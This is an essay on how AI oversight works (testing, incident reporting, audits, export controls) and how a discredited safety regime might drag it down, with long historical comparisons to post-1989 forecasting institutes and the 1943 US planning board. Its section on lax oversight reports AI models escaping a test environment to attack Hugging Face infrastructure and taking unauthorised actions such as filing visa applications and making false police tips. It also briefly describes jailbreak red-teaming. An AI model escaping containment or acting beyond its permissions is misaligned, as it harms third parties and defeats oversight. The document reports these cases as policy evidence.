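# How a discredited AI safety regime could bring down AI oversight as a whole, and which designs would survive

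## What is AI oversight made of, and what would it mean for it to be discredited?

In AI oversight, people outside an AI developer find out what its systems can do and hold the developer to requirements. Government institutes, regulators, private auditors and independent researchers all take part. Most of the work concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. A handful of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested such models only since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The United States set up a similar unit under President Joe Biden, and California and the European Union have since written some requirements for developers into law.

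New governments sometimes abolish an institution's useful work along with the parts people hated, as happened to forecasting in Central and Eastern Europe after 1989. Whether this could happen to AI oversight depends partly on what it consists of and which parts people would want to abolish.

### Six functions

A function is a piece of work that different bodies could in principle do. AI oversight has at least six.

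Testing before release lets outsiders examine a model while its developer can still change it or hold it back. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that in the weeks before its model Fable 5 launched, the US government, the UK institute, several private organisations and the company's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards. They were looking for jailbreaks, tricks that get a model to give help it should refuse. The statement reports that none of them found one that worked across a wide range of hacking tasks. American developers submit to such tests by choice. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reports that an executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for them to offer models to the government for up to 30 days before trusted partners get them. The White House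 finalised its testing framework in August but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

Testers can measure a model's capabilities at any time, not only around its launch. In June 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Three weeks later the US testing unit, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), completed its evaluation. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) put the model's overall capabilities level with those of GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025, which implies a lag of about six months. UK AISI has tracked this lag for cyber skills and found that recent open models perform like closed ones released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. Officials can use this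 kind of data to estimate when an ability that one company now controls will be available in a model anyone can download.

Governments collect incident reports to learn what has already gone wrong. Under SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier developers, companies must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury. Members of the public can also report incidents, according to a summary of the bill posted by the law firm Sidley. The office will publish anonymised totals each year from 2027, according to another law firm, McGuireWoods (2025). What gets reported depends on how the law defines an incident, and LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* finds the definitions in both California and the EU inadequate. In California,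 the theft of a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. The EU's AI Act counts "serious harm to property", which seems to mean physical objects, so many cyberattacks would not qualify. The European Commission interprets the duty more broadly, but its interpretation does not bind the courts.

SB 53 also makes large developers publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, the bill set no particular standard and asked developers only to explain "whether and how" they deal with risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including for false statements, so a company faces more legal risk for misdescribing its precautions than for having weak ones.

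An auditor checks whether a company does what it has written down. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. They settled the date with the Super Intelligence Force, the Trump administration's AI task force. The pledge is voluntary and sets no deadline for the auditors to finish.

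The last component of AI oversight is the power to delay or forbid. *Article 93* of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission's AI Office has been able to use that power since August 2026, along with fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover, though the Commission calls informal compliance talks the office's "first tool of choice". The US government used export law instead. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could access its Fable and Mythos models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called the step unprecedented. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone to be sure of complying.

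People object to some of these functions much more than others. Publishing a measurement of a Chinese model does not harm an American developer, while an order to withdraw a product cuts off the developer's customers the same evening. Bundling means putting contested and uncontested functions into one body, law or budget, so that they survive or fail together.

### Function, body, regime and order

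An oversight function can continue after the body that performs it closes if another body does the same work. The US testing unit is now called CAISSI. Its tasks include making voluntary agreements with developers and evaluating capabilities that bear on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The UK institute does much of the same work for the UK government, and in the summer of 2026 the two bodies jointly assessed the cyber skills of a model called Kimi K3. If either closed, the other could continue part of the work.

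Testers need access to the models, and a foreign government can interfere with that access. The Trump administration had asked American developers not to share new models with the UK institute before release. It dropped the request in October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which relayed a Telegraph report.

A body can also stay open while one of its functions lapses. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), a story by the Associated Press, described CAISSI in November as a unit that had $10 million a year (about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget), had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said the White House had recently asked it to report informally to one of its offices. A count of surviving bodies would include CAISSI, even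 though people who relied on its published assessments have lost a source of information.

A safety regime is the set of rules, bodies and practices through which a government carries out AI oversight at a given time. The current federal regime in the United States consists largely of voluntary pledges, the task force and CAISSI, whereas the regimes in California and the EU rest on statutes. Each regime has a political order behind it, meaning the party, coalition or system of rule whose authority and ideas support it. An order can be as small as a single presidency or as large as forty years of communist rule, so lessons from the collapse of communist rule apply only partly to a lost election. Parts of a regime can also outlast the order that made them. President Donald Trump repealed Biden's executive order on AI, but the testing unit from Biden's time still exists, under its third name.

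### The argument in five steps

The worry that a discredited regime could also bring down useful oversight rests on the following steps, each of which needs its own kind of evidence.

1. *A safety regime becomes identified with one political order.* Opinion research and the public record of who backs what can test this. Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, thinks it has already happened in the United States, where the mood "swung against Democrats, and against tech regulation, and safety policy was associated with both". That is one observer's judgement, about politicians more than voters. Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025) saw less partisan division over technology in the electorate than over most other issues.
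2. *The regime fails, or many people come to resent it.* The record of AI oversight since 2023 bears on how likely this is. Surveys and experiments can show whether there is spillover, that is, whether distrust of one measure spreads to others that people associate with it.
3. *The order's opponents gain power.* Ordinary politics supplies this step sooner or later, and AI need not be the reason.
4. *The new holders of power remove the whole bundle.* Historical cases show that this can happen and also that it can fail to happen, but historians write more about dramatic losses than about offices that quietly carried on. Statistics on the abolition of public bodies give a rate. They count bodies, though, and so can miss work that moved elsewhere, or work that stopped behind an unchanged nameplate.
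5. *The lost functions are slow to return.* Only cases with dates at both ends can show the rebuild time, the years between losing a function and having it back at comparable quality. There are reasons to expect a delay. Skilled staff find other jobs, developers have to agree to access all over again, and a broken series of measurements stays broken for the missing years.

The argument needs all five steps. If, for illustration, each step had a 70% chance of happening once the earlier ones had, the chance of all five would be 0.7 to the fifth power, or about 17%. And to stop the chain, someone designing an institution has to prevent only one step. But oversight can also fade without any of these steps. CAISSI's public assessments, for example, stopped in the summer of 2026 with the same president in office.

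### Too much or too little

A regime is discredited when people widely believe that it has failed, overreached, been captured by a special interest or served one political side. That belief can have consequences even if it is unfair. It matters which accusation people believe, because the accusations push policy in different directions.

Overreach means forbidding, delaying or demanding more than the danger justifies, and it usually brings calls for less oversight. The order of 12 June comes closest to an example so far. Anthropic said the order gave no specific details of the security concern. The company understood the concern to be a narrow jailbreak, and said the flaws it had exposed were minor, already known, and within the ability of other public models to find. It argued that applying the same standard across the industry would halt nearly all new releases. Some European lawmakers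 spoke of an American "kill switch".

Yet Anthropic repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, cooperate on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. The department kept the option of reimposing the controls. So the dispute about overreach ended with the company and the government cooperating somewhat more than before. The episode is weak evidence about how a wider public would react to a longer ban, because Anthropic was a single firm with an unusual public position on regulation, and it wanted its product available again.

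Oversight is lax when it misses or tolerates a danger it should have caught, and people usually respond by demanding more oversight. The clearest cases come from 2026. In July, OpenAI models escaped a test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to LawAI, roughly 1,200 AI agents were involved, and 700 of them joined the attack. California's government then ordered a review of SB 53, asking for a definition of reportable incidents that would cover such a loss of control.

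Something similar happened in Washington in October, under an administration that had preferred to let companies regulate themselves. Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website. Police in Philadelphia said they had received a false homicide tip from another Anthropic model. The task force responded that reporting and repairing such incidents was "not optional" (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). The task force named no penalty for companies that don't report, so the mandate may be weaker than its wording suggests.

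The five-step argument therefore fits overreach much better than laxity. A government elected in anger at lax oversight might well close the responsible office, but it would have strong reason to give the work to a stricter one. Laxity threatens the functions themselves only if people conclude that testing and reporting are useless, rather than that officials did too little of them. If people believe oversight has been captured, whether they want to strengthen it or cut it back depends on who they think captured it. Critics who fear that CAISSI will mute its findings to please the technology industry want a more independent tester, while those who think a movement of AI-risk advocates has captured policy want less of the policy.

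### Two kinds of backlash

Press coverage uses the word "backlash" for two opposing reactions. The Brookings commentary, from May 2025, meant a backlash against AI. It cited a survey in which 72% of American adults had concerns about the technology, and predicted that the public would demand more regulation as harms accumulated. Techdirt's *2024*, a review of that year in AI debate, meant a backlash against "AI panic". This backlash was aimed at groups with funding from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement concerned with catastrophic risk, and at proposals such as a strict licensing regime for developers. Writing from the opposing side, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, has described how the portrayal of regulation as a barrier to innovation became the Trump administration's main message.

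The five-step argument starts only with a backlash against oversight, not with one against AI. A poll in which most people distrust AI is no evidence that they would welcome the end of model testing, and probably suggests they would oppose it. Still, a backlash against AI could lead to one against oversight. Public anger at AI might produce a strict regime in a hurry, with one office responsible for both measuring and forbidding, and that regime would then have to survive opposition from the people it had annoyed.

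## What happened to forecasting in Central and Eastern Europe after 1989?

Communist governments in Central and Eastern Europe paid for a great deal of long-range forecasting because they planned their economies centrally. To set production targets for the next five years, planners needed some idea of technology, population and demand over the next fifteen or twenty. The researchers who supplied the forecasts mostly called their work prognostics (*prognostika* in Czech), a name that set it apart from Western futurology, which party ideologists dismissed as bourgeois. Much of this work stopped after communist rule collapsed between 1989 and 1991. The episode is relevant to the last two steps of the argument about AI oversight, which concern whether new holders of power remove useful work along with what they hated, and how long that work takes to return.

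Much of the evidence comes from one book, *Futures Studies in the European Ex Socialist Countries* (Nováky, Ramba Varga and Kalas Kőszegi, 2001), which collects accounts by forecasters from ten countries and answers to a questionnaire. Most of the contributors had spent years in the field, and several ran organisations that depended on public interest in it. They knew what had happened better than almost anyone, but they also had reason to describe the decline as a loss and to blame it on others.

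### Forecasting for the plan

In Czechoslovakia in the 1970s and 1980s, official forecasting served the five-year plans. Futurologists in the 1960s already called this kind of work "forecasting, when the future is known". According to Frantisek Petrasek's Czech chapter for Nováky and colleagues, three bodies divided the work. The Ministry of Technology forecast quantities and innovations for all main products over the next 15 years. The Academy of Sciences, the state's network of research institutes, listed the most promising fields of science and the staff and equipment they would need. The State Planning Committee added a long-term vision that took the Communist Party's preferences as goals. Nobody in this system analysed markets, and only marginal studies covered environmental effects.

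The Soviet Union did something similar on a much larger scale. From 1972, more than fifty commissions, drawing on some 20,000 to 30,000 people, prepared 20-year forecasts for each branch of the economy. Igor Bestuzhev-Lada, who worked on social forecasting at the Soviet Academy of Sciences, says these were top-secret requests for more money, which the planners ignored. East German leaders classified studies whose results they disliked, such as research on right-wing extremism among young people. Hungary was less restrictive. Its National Planning Office commissioned forecasts from outside researchers, who by the 1980s were trying to become independent of planning.

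Yet forecasting also gave critics somewhere to work. A forecaster could show that current policy would end badly and present this as a technical finding. Potůček (2007), in *Czech public policy as a scientific discipline and object of research*, recalls starting his career in a modelling department led by Miloš Zeman at Sportpropag, an enterprise of the Czechoslovak sports association. The department published a collection of papers openly critical of the state of Czechoslovak science, and the authorities closed the department in 1984 for political reasons. From 1985, more than a hundred intellectuals met twice a month at the Czechoslovak Scientific and Technological Society to discuss alternatives to the existing politics. Officials banned the meetings in 1987, but a year later the organisers were holding public conferences again and printing the best papers in an unofficial journal, *Prognostika*.

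Romanian forecasters ran into trouble over the idea of "several possible futures", since a plan allows only one. Their centre in Bucharest lost its premises in 1977, and its director, Mihai Botez, later became a well-known dissident. So by 1989 prognostics was associated with both the regimes and their critics, and it wasn't obvious which people would remember.

### The Forecasting Institute

The Forecasting Institute of the Czechoslovak Academy of Sciences, in Prague, had both kinds of association. Its staff could discuss problems and solutions fairly freely, according to Potůček. But its director, the economist Waltr Komárek, consistently censored its summary reports on ideological grounds, including the practical recommendations sent to the party leadership. The Institute of Forecasting SAS, a sister institute at the Slovak Academy of Sciences, lists Komárek, Václav Klaus, Miloš Zeman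 and Vladimír Dlouhý as members of the Prague reform team. By the late 1980s the Czechoslovak public was "enthralled by prognostika", according to *Forecasting the Post-Socialist Future*, a study of the field under late socialism. The institute's economists were an important part of a new class of professionals who were openly unhappy with the state of the economy and politics.

In November 1989 the Velvet Revolution ended communist rule, and the forecasters moved into government. Komárek and Dlouhý became ministers. Klaus became finance minister in December 1989 and was prime minister from 1992 until the end of 1997. Zeman took over the Czech Social Democrats and became prime minister in 1998. Klaus and Zeman both later served as president.

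The institute they had worked in did not survive. Studený (2020), in *„… byly deformovány jak kádrově, tak z hlediska vědecké nezávislosti…*, traces how its leaders and its new academic council tried to convince the academy that it still had a legitimate purpose. Together with other economists at the academy, they tried to adapt to the new conditions, but the academy's leaders rejected these attempts. After Czechoslovakia split into two states at the start of 1993, the first general assembly of the new Czech Academy of Sciences dissolved the institute that same year.

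The institute closed while people from it were running the country, possibly because it was no longer needed as a refuge. Once critics could speak in parliament and write in newspapers, they had less need to speak from an academic institute, and the best known of them had left anyway.

Klaus also distrusted the kind of state that would use long-range forecasts. *Havel versus Klaus* (Potucek 1999) quotes him naming Friedrich Hayek, an economist who opposed central planning, as his main influence, particularly on the dangers of "government intervention, constructivism, and social engineering". The research behind the article also found that the governments Klaus led as prime minister underestimated professional expertise. But an assembly of the academy decided to close the institute, and Klaus's lack of interest in forecasts doesn't show that he was responsible.

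The academy's scientists may have thought the institute compromised. Studený takes the title of his article from a quotation that reads, in English, "they were deformed both in terms of staff and academic independence". The institute was open to that charge because its director had censored advice to the party. Its public reputation is harder to fit into this explanation. Studený (2022), in *The Forecasting Institute and the Betrayed Revolution*, followed the institute through the Czech press. He found that it gained a place in a romantic story of the revolution at the beginning of the 1990s, but eventually disappeared from that story. It also appeared in a satirical story in which the revolution had been a betrayal, and it returned to the newspapers mainly in the 2010s. So the public doesn't seem to have simply hated the institute in the years before it closed. If stigma led to its closure,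 that stigma was probably strongest among fellow scientists, who may also have been competing with the institute for money.

### Eight countries compared

The closest comparison is Slovakia, because its institute was founded in the same country, under a sister academy, and also lost senior staff to government. The Institute of Forecasting SAS opened in Bratislava in 1989, partly because Slovak leaders had seen the Prague institute succeed. Straight after the revolution, two of its employees became deputy prime ministers of the Slovak Republic and two became ministers. The institute survived, and its remaining staff worked on immediate problems, such as scenarios for economic reform, farm policy and the design of a telecommunications market, before returning to long-range forecasting. The loss of staff therefore can't by itself explain why the Prague institute closed. One possible difference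 is that the Bratislava institute was new in 1989 and had little past work to be criticised for.

The table below summarises what happened in eight countries, mostly as their own forecasters described it to Nováky and colleagues.

| Country | After 1989 | Signs of revival |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Czech Republic | Academy dissolves the Forecasting Institute in 1993 | New university centre in 2000 |
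| Slovakia | Institute survives, long-range work pauses | European-funded scenarios from 1992, national forecast to 2015 from 1997 |
| Hungary | Planning office disappears, university group survives | Study of vocational training in 1996–97, technology foresight in 1999–2000 |
| Poland | Academy committee continues without a break | Long-term strategy in 1995 |
| Romania | Planning committee disappears, new economic forecasting institute opens in 1990 | National strategy for sustainable development in 1999 |
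| Estonia | New institute opens in 1991, interest falls from 1992 | Interest rises again from 1994–95 |
| East Germany | Almost nothing remains | None as a separate field |
| Russia | Forecasting network collapses by 1991 | New association of forecasters in 1997 |

Forecasters who worked in universities and academies generally fared better than those who worked inside the planning system. In Hungary, the researchers at the Budapest University of Economics had spent years in the National Planning Department, but they also taught students, received money from the Hungarian Academy of Sciences and belonged to an international federation, which held its world conference in Budapest in 1990. In 1989 they became a department of "futures research and planning", and in 1992 an independent department without "planning" in its name. The Polish Academy's committee, which dates from 1969, survived by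 shifting after 1989 from mostly trying to predict what Poland would look like to asking what the country should do to be ready for several possible futures. Andrzej Karpinski, the committee's scientific secretary, admits that until 1995 it spent much of its effort defending the idea of thinking about the future at all.

Short-range forecasting fared much better than long-range forecasting. Romania's Institute for Economic Forecasting built macroeconomic models for the central bank, several ministries and the World Bank. In Hungary, commercial banks and the finance ministry took up economic forecasting in the 1990s. These customers wanted forecasts of inflation and growth for the next year or two, and hardly anyone wanted to pay for a forecast of what the country would be like in 2010.

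East Germany is weak evidence of what a political reversal does to a working institution, because it had little futures research to lose. Karlheinz Steinmüller, who wrote the chapter on East Germany, found that some researchers had moved into technology assessment, but that futures studies as such left "no heritage". The country never had a journal or university courses in the field, and its one specialised institute was short-lived. Steinmüller adds that West German universities had some of the same gaps.

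In Russia the state budget had paid for the forecasters' conferences and publications. When the money stopped, most of the activity stopped too, although the official institute and commissions still existed on paper. Russians evidently still wanted forecasts, because dozens of "centres of analysis and prognosis" sprang up and earned good money by predicting elections and the dollar exchange rate. In Bestuzhev-Lada's view, their predictions were almost always wrong.

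### The 1999 questionnaire

Viorica Ramba Varga, a Romanian historian and one of the book's editors, devised a questionnaire to make the countries comparable. The editors sent it to experienced futurists and scientific societies in 1999. Its six questions covered institutes, fields of research, important studies, changes during the transition, prospects for revival, and young people's interest in the future. Varga wrote up the answers and warned that not every country had answered every question, and that the result had "numerous gaps" and subjective elements. The answers came from a small circle of specialists, and the survey did not collect the staff numbers or budgets that would have shown how large the decline was.

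The fourth question was whether interest had declined and why, with examples of possible reasons: decision-makers' lack of interest, a lack of vision about the importance of different fields, and the public's loss of interest in anything more than a year ahead. The Slovak respondent gave the same three reasons in nearly the same words. Such answers are weak evidence because the question may have suggested them.

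Reasons that were not on the form deserve more weight. Those in the Polish answer were a rush towards short-term gain, criticism of the old planning and forecasting, the failures of forecasts from before 1989, and a tendency to confuse new strategic studies with old-style prediction. The main reason in the Romanian answer was a general rejection of anything that recalled social or economic planning. It also described high inflation and a slump in which companies thought mostly about survival. Bestuzhev-Lada, answering for Russia, blamed a lack of dialogue with decision-makers and a public tired of endless prophecies of doom.

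Varga herself attributed the decline to a lack of money, indifferent decision-makers, growing uncertainty and a public taste for the "palpable immediate". She left out the reaction against planning, though it had been cited as a cause in both Poland and Romania. She also suspected that interest in the future was falling worldwide, which would mean that some of the decline had nothing to do with communism.

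### Was it stigma?

The stigma explanation is that people turned against forecasting because it reminded them of central planning. This would be a case of spillover, and some direct evidence supports it. The Romanian answer is one piece. Karpinski also describes a wave of hostile articles in the Polish press, with titles such as "The poverty of prognoses". He writes that the word "futurology" became pejorative and still affected public opinion around 2000, although the committee had completely changed its methods by then.

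But forecasting also declined where it had a good reputation. Estonia had done little official forecasting under Soviet rule. In 1987 Edgar Savisaar, who ran a department at the Estonian State Planning Committee, started a public contest for scenarios of the country's economic future. More than 30 teams finished, and their work supplied arguments for a project to make Estonia economically independent of Moscow. Savisaar became prime minister in 1990, and his advisers had researchers compare "liberal", "green" and "continuing trends" models of development. Estonians could follow the comparison on television. Forecasting was therefore associated with national independence, but interest still fell from 1992. Erik Terk, director of the Estonian Institute for Futures Studies, attributes this to problems of survival and the short-term tasks of economic restructuring. This suggests that economic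 crisis alone can interrupt long-range work. The decline lasted only two or three years, which may mean that forecasting recovers faster where it carries no stigma.

Staff losses clearly reduced what the remaining forecasters could do. Stefan Zajac, the institute's director, reports that in Slovakia many of the most competent specialists entered politics and others found better-paid jobs in private companies. Former forecasters in power could have made up for these losses, as they briefly did in Estonia, but only if they wanted forecasts, and Klaus didn't.

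Poor forecasts are a less convincing explanation. Futures researchers failed to foresee the collapse of the system they worked in, and Polish critics held this against them. But Varga points out that Western institutes also failed to foresee it, along with the oil crisis of 1973. Forecasting survived in the West despite these failures.

The loss of customers explains more of the pattern. Planning offices had ordered the forecasts, and their successors had no use for a fifteen-year estimate of industrial output. Hideg, Gáspár and Márton, in *The 50-Year History of Academic Futures Studies in Hungary*, write that the institutions that had put futures researchers' work into practice collapsed, and that the new ones were busy building a multi-party democracy and a market economy. Forecasting recovered when somebody needed it again, even where its reputation was still poor. Mircea Malitza, who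 wrote the Romanian chapter, considers the start of negotiations to join the European Union the decisive factor in changing officials' attitudes. Terk also mentions pressure from the EU, the United Nations and the World Bank, and complains that Estonian officials wrote long-term strategies mainly because outsiders demanded them.

These two explanations overlap, however. Governments abolished planning offices because they rejected planning, and forecasting lost its main customer as a result. Forecasting was bundled with planning through the budget, and this kind of bundling can destroy useful work even if nobody objects to the work itself. In Poland and Romania, hostility to forecasting then made things worse. In Prague, the loss of a customer doesn't fully explain the academy's decision to close an institute, and some form of stigma plausibly contributed.

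### How much was worth keeping?

Much of the lost work had been nearly useless. Soviet publishers released more than 500 scholarly books on forecasting between 1966 and 1991. By Bestuzhev-Lada's account, almost all of them explained how to forecast, and only a few predicted anything. The secret forecasts were no better, because officials at several levels removed whatever might displease the level above. In Hungary, a university group led by Géza Kovács produced a vision of the country in 2000 that partly described what its members wanted. They started from a "desired" national product of $4,000 per head and worked out what kind of economy would be needed to reach it.

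Some of the later work was more valuable. In the 1980s a Hungarian team modelled the economy and the environment together and found no strategy that was good for both unless the relationship between them changed radically. In 1983 the Czechoslovak government ordered a social and economic forecast up to 2010. The Slovak part warned that small changes looked safer but were riskier than the thorough restructuring the country needed. It was published as a book in 1991, after the revolution had already settled whether to restructure.

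Perhaps the most useful product of the 1980s was a group of people who had spent years thinking about alternatives. According to Potůček, such researchers, not all of them forecasters, gave the Civic Forum, the movement that led the revolution, programmes on many subjects between November 1989 and June 1990. One group drafted a reform of the health system within five months. This kind of preparation is hard to improvise once a crisis has begun, and counting correct and incorrect predictions doesn't measure it.

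It's much harder to say how much harm the later gap did. According to Potůček's *Deficity a možnosti strategického řízení v České republice* ("Deficits and possibilities of strategic management in the Czech Republic"), the government practically stopped producing strategic documents in 1992, and those that appeared up to 1997 were mostly non-binding declarations. During the same decade, careless regulation and fraud cost Czech public funds more than 100 billion crowns, or over $3 billion, by what Potůček calls a modest estimate. Better supervision of banks and investment funds might have prevented some of these losses, but there is no good evidence that a forecasting institute would have.

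### The slow return

Czech forecasting never vanished completely. Enthusiasts founded a Civic Futurological Society in 1990, and in 1992 a small centre at the University of Economics in Prague began to coordinate research and publish textbooks. Petrasek describes both, but also writes that no research or teaching unit existed until 2000. That is hard to reconcile with the 1992 centre, unless he meant a permanent unit with its own research staff.

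The government became interested in forecasting again under Zeman, the former head of the Sportpropag department. In 1999 his cabinet set up a Council for Social and Economic Strategy, which had little beyond the prime minister's support. The council drafted the outline of a law on strategic planning, which the government judged premature. The council also tried to write a long-term programme for the whole country while ministries and regions were already finishing their own plans. Between 1999 and 2001 the government replaced the council's entire membership three times. Potůček also notes that officials had too little experience of forecasting to do the work well, as one would expect after a gap of several years.

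In 2000 the council handed its work on long-term visions to the new Centre for Social and Economic Strategies (CESES) at Charles University in Prague. The next government abolished the council in 2003 and replaced it with a council for sustainable development, which in practice prepared only one document. The abolished council had failed mainly because it had no authority over ministries and few politicians cared about it. There was no revolution this time, and the Social Democrats were still the largest party in government. Potůček, who headed CESES and had every reason to advertise its influence, wrote in 2007 that its dealings with politicians had consisted largely of one-off projects with no lasting effect on policy.

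Forecasting survived as a discipline in Hungary but was little used. In 1999–2000 the National Committee for Technological Development ran a technology foresight programme, which set out possible futures for Hungarian technology up to 2050. From 2007 to 2009 the country's Economic and Social Council commissioned scenarios for 2025 and involved various stakeholders. No further commissions followed, and Hideg and colleagues conclude that the connection between research and practice in Hungary was never properly renewed. The time it took to rebuild forecasting therefore depends on what counts as rebuilding. Polish forecasters had a national strategy within six years of 1989, and Czech ones had a new research centre seven years after the old institute closed. If rebuilding means that a government regularly asks for and uses forecasters' advice, Hungary has not managed it in more than three decades.

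*Shortfall of Strategic Governance and Strategic Management in the Czech Republic* (Ochrana, Plaček and Půček, 2016) gives the longest view of the Czech case, covering central government from 1989 to 2016 and drawing on two studies inside the ministries. Central government had no units responsible for generating strategic ideas, and policy staff spent much of their time on operational and administrative tasks. Ochrana and colleagues attribute the shortfall mainly to the low capacity of Czech governments in general and to a persistent distrust of strategic governance among right-wing governments in particular.

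That distrust could be a legacy of communist planning or an ordinary belief in small government, like the one Klaus took from Hayek. If the memory of planning had made Czechs in general distrustful, we would expect left-wing governments to share the distrust, but a left-wing government created the strategy council. Governments of both kinds also had low capacity, which a change of attitude at the top would not have been enough to fix.

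## Where else have useful functions been lost with a resented institution?

The Czechoslovak Forecasting Institute closed after a revolution, but useful functions can also be lost when an ordinary legislature or a new minister closes an unpopular body. This happened to national planning in the United States in 1943, technology assessment in Congress in 1995, the Iraqi state in 2003, local audit in England after 2010 and famine warning in 2025.

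In each case, it helps to ask whether the people who abolished the institution wanted its useful work to stop, knew they would lose that work and went ahead anyway, or lost it by accident because they gave it no thought or assumed somebody else would do it. The answer matters for AI oversight because a warning that model testing is about to end could change the mind of a politician who hadn't noticed, but would only encourage one who wants the testing to end.

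### The National Resources Planning Board, 1943

President Franklin Roosevelt's administration set up the board in July 1933 to plan public works during the Depression. It changed its name several times and gradually took on broader social and economic questions. The historian Patrick Reagan, in *National Resources Planning Board (NRPB)*, calls it the only national planning agency in US history.

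Many Republicans and conservative Democrats distrusted the National Resources Planning Board as part of the New Deal, Roosevelt's programme of economic intervention, and some feared that planning would lead to socialism. FEE's *FDR, Uncle Fred, and the NRPB* (2012), a hostile account from a free-market foundation, describes the board's popular pamphlets as propaganda for planning. It also blames the chairman, Roosevelt's uncle Frederic Delano, for never making friends in Congress because he was so anxious not to exploit his family connection.

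The board also had opponents who cared more about protecting their own authority than about ideology. In a memorandum of January 1940, now held by the Shapell Manuscript Foundation, Roosevelt told his secretary of war that the Army Corps of Engineers was reportedly lobbying against the board's funding. The engineers built dams and flood defences, and the board wanted a say in which ones the country needed. Brown (1995), in *State Capacity and Political Choice*, cites a report from the same month in which Sam Rayburn, then the House majority leader, said the real opposition came from the engineers.

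The board's useful work consisted mostly of surveys. According to Reagan, its small staff and temporary consultants produced the first national inventories of important American resources, with studies of land, water, population, industry and transport. In *The National Resources Planning Board; A Chapter in American Planning Experience* (1944), Charles Merriam, the board's vice-chairman, counted seventy major publications. One was a 640-page study of welfare programmes, which the Social Security Administration's *Report of the National Resources Planning Board* describes as the most thorough documentation then available. The board also combined federal agencies' six-year construction plans into one programme, so that the government would have projects ready if unemployment rose.

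Congress ended the board by refusing to fund it. Roosevelt asked for $1.4 million for the year from July 1943, but the House Appropriations Committee removed the item. In February, a supporter proposed $415,000 for a similar council, but Representative Everett Dirksen objected that no law authorised the spending, and the chair upheld the objection. The editors' notes to the National Park Service's *Franklin D. Roosevelt and Conservation* describe these events. In May the Senate voted for $200,000 after a long debate in which Senators Taft, Tydings and Byrd attacked the board and its predecessors as unauthorised, useless and dangerous. The House refused to approve the money.

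The welfare study probably hardened an opposition that already existed. Some explanations include it because it was meant as a blueprint for expanding the New Deal after the war, but Roosevelt formally sent it to Congress only on 10 March, weeks after the House committee had dropped the funding.

In its appropriations act of 26 June, the U.S. Congress (1943) gave the board $50,000 to wind up, barred other sources of money from supplementing that sum, abolished the board from 31 August and sent its files to the National Archives. The act also provided that the board's functions "shall not be transferred to any other agency" and that nobody should perform them after that date unless a later law allowed it. Legislators who only wanted to save money would have had no reason to forbid another agency from doing the work with its own staff, so planning itself was clearly a target.

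Even so, part of the board's work resumed within five weeks. On 4 October, *Executive Order 9384* (Roosevelt, 1943) required all federal agencies involved in public works to prepare long-range construction programmes, revise them every year and submit them to the Bureau of the Budget. Its main legal authority was the Budget and Accounting Act of 1921, which Congress had left intact. The Bureau, like the board, had been receiving agencies' six-year plans since 1940. The order remained in force until January 1979, according to the Federal Register.

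Other pieces returned in weaker forms. The departments concerned with rivers had coordinated their surveys under a 1939 agreement that the board had joined. In 1943 they signed a similar agreement with the Federal Power Commission and formed a committee that couldn't make its members follow its decisions. In its final report to Roosevelt, the board had warned that such committees had not been "uniformly or conspicuously successful", partly because the agencies on them had overlapping jobs. Economic advice returned in 1946, when Congress created the Council of Economic Advisers. Brown, who has read the archives of both the board and the council, found that they did much the same work of informing presidents about economic trends.

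The ban on transferring functions was therefore weaker than it looks. A legislature can easily close a named office, but a "function" is hard to define precisely, and a president who wants the work done can often find a different statute that covers it. Roosevelt did want it done, and on the day the board closed he wrote to Delano that Congress "can't stop the good work of planning". The same clause might have been much more effective under a president who agreed with Congress. No comparable body ever took over the board's broad surveys, which brought together subjects ranging from land to population.

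### De-Baathification and the Iraqi army, 2003

The Baath Party governed Iraq from 1968 until April 2003, mostly under Saddam Hussein. Its security services tortured and killed opponents, and the army took part in massacres of Kurds and Shia Muslims. After an American-led coalition overthrew Saddam, many Iraqis wanted both the party and the army gone.

But the party and the state were hard to separate. Teachers, doctors and engineers often joined the party to get a job or a promotion, and senior civil servants had little choice but to join. The army guarded borders and ammunition depots, and its wages supported hundreds of thousands of families.

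L. Paul Bremer, the American who headed the Coalition Provisional Authority, signed the two decisive orders within days of arriving. Order Number 1, issued on 16 May 2003, banned the top four ranks of the Baath Party from public employment. It also removed any full party member from the top three layers of management in ministries, state companies, universities and hospitals. Order Number 2, a week later, dissolved the armed forces, the defence ministry and several security agencies.

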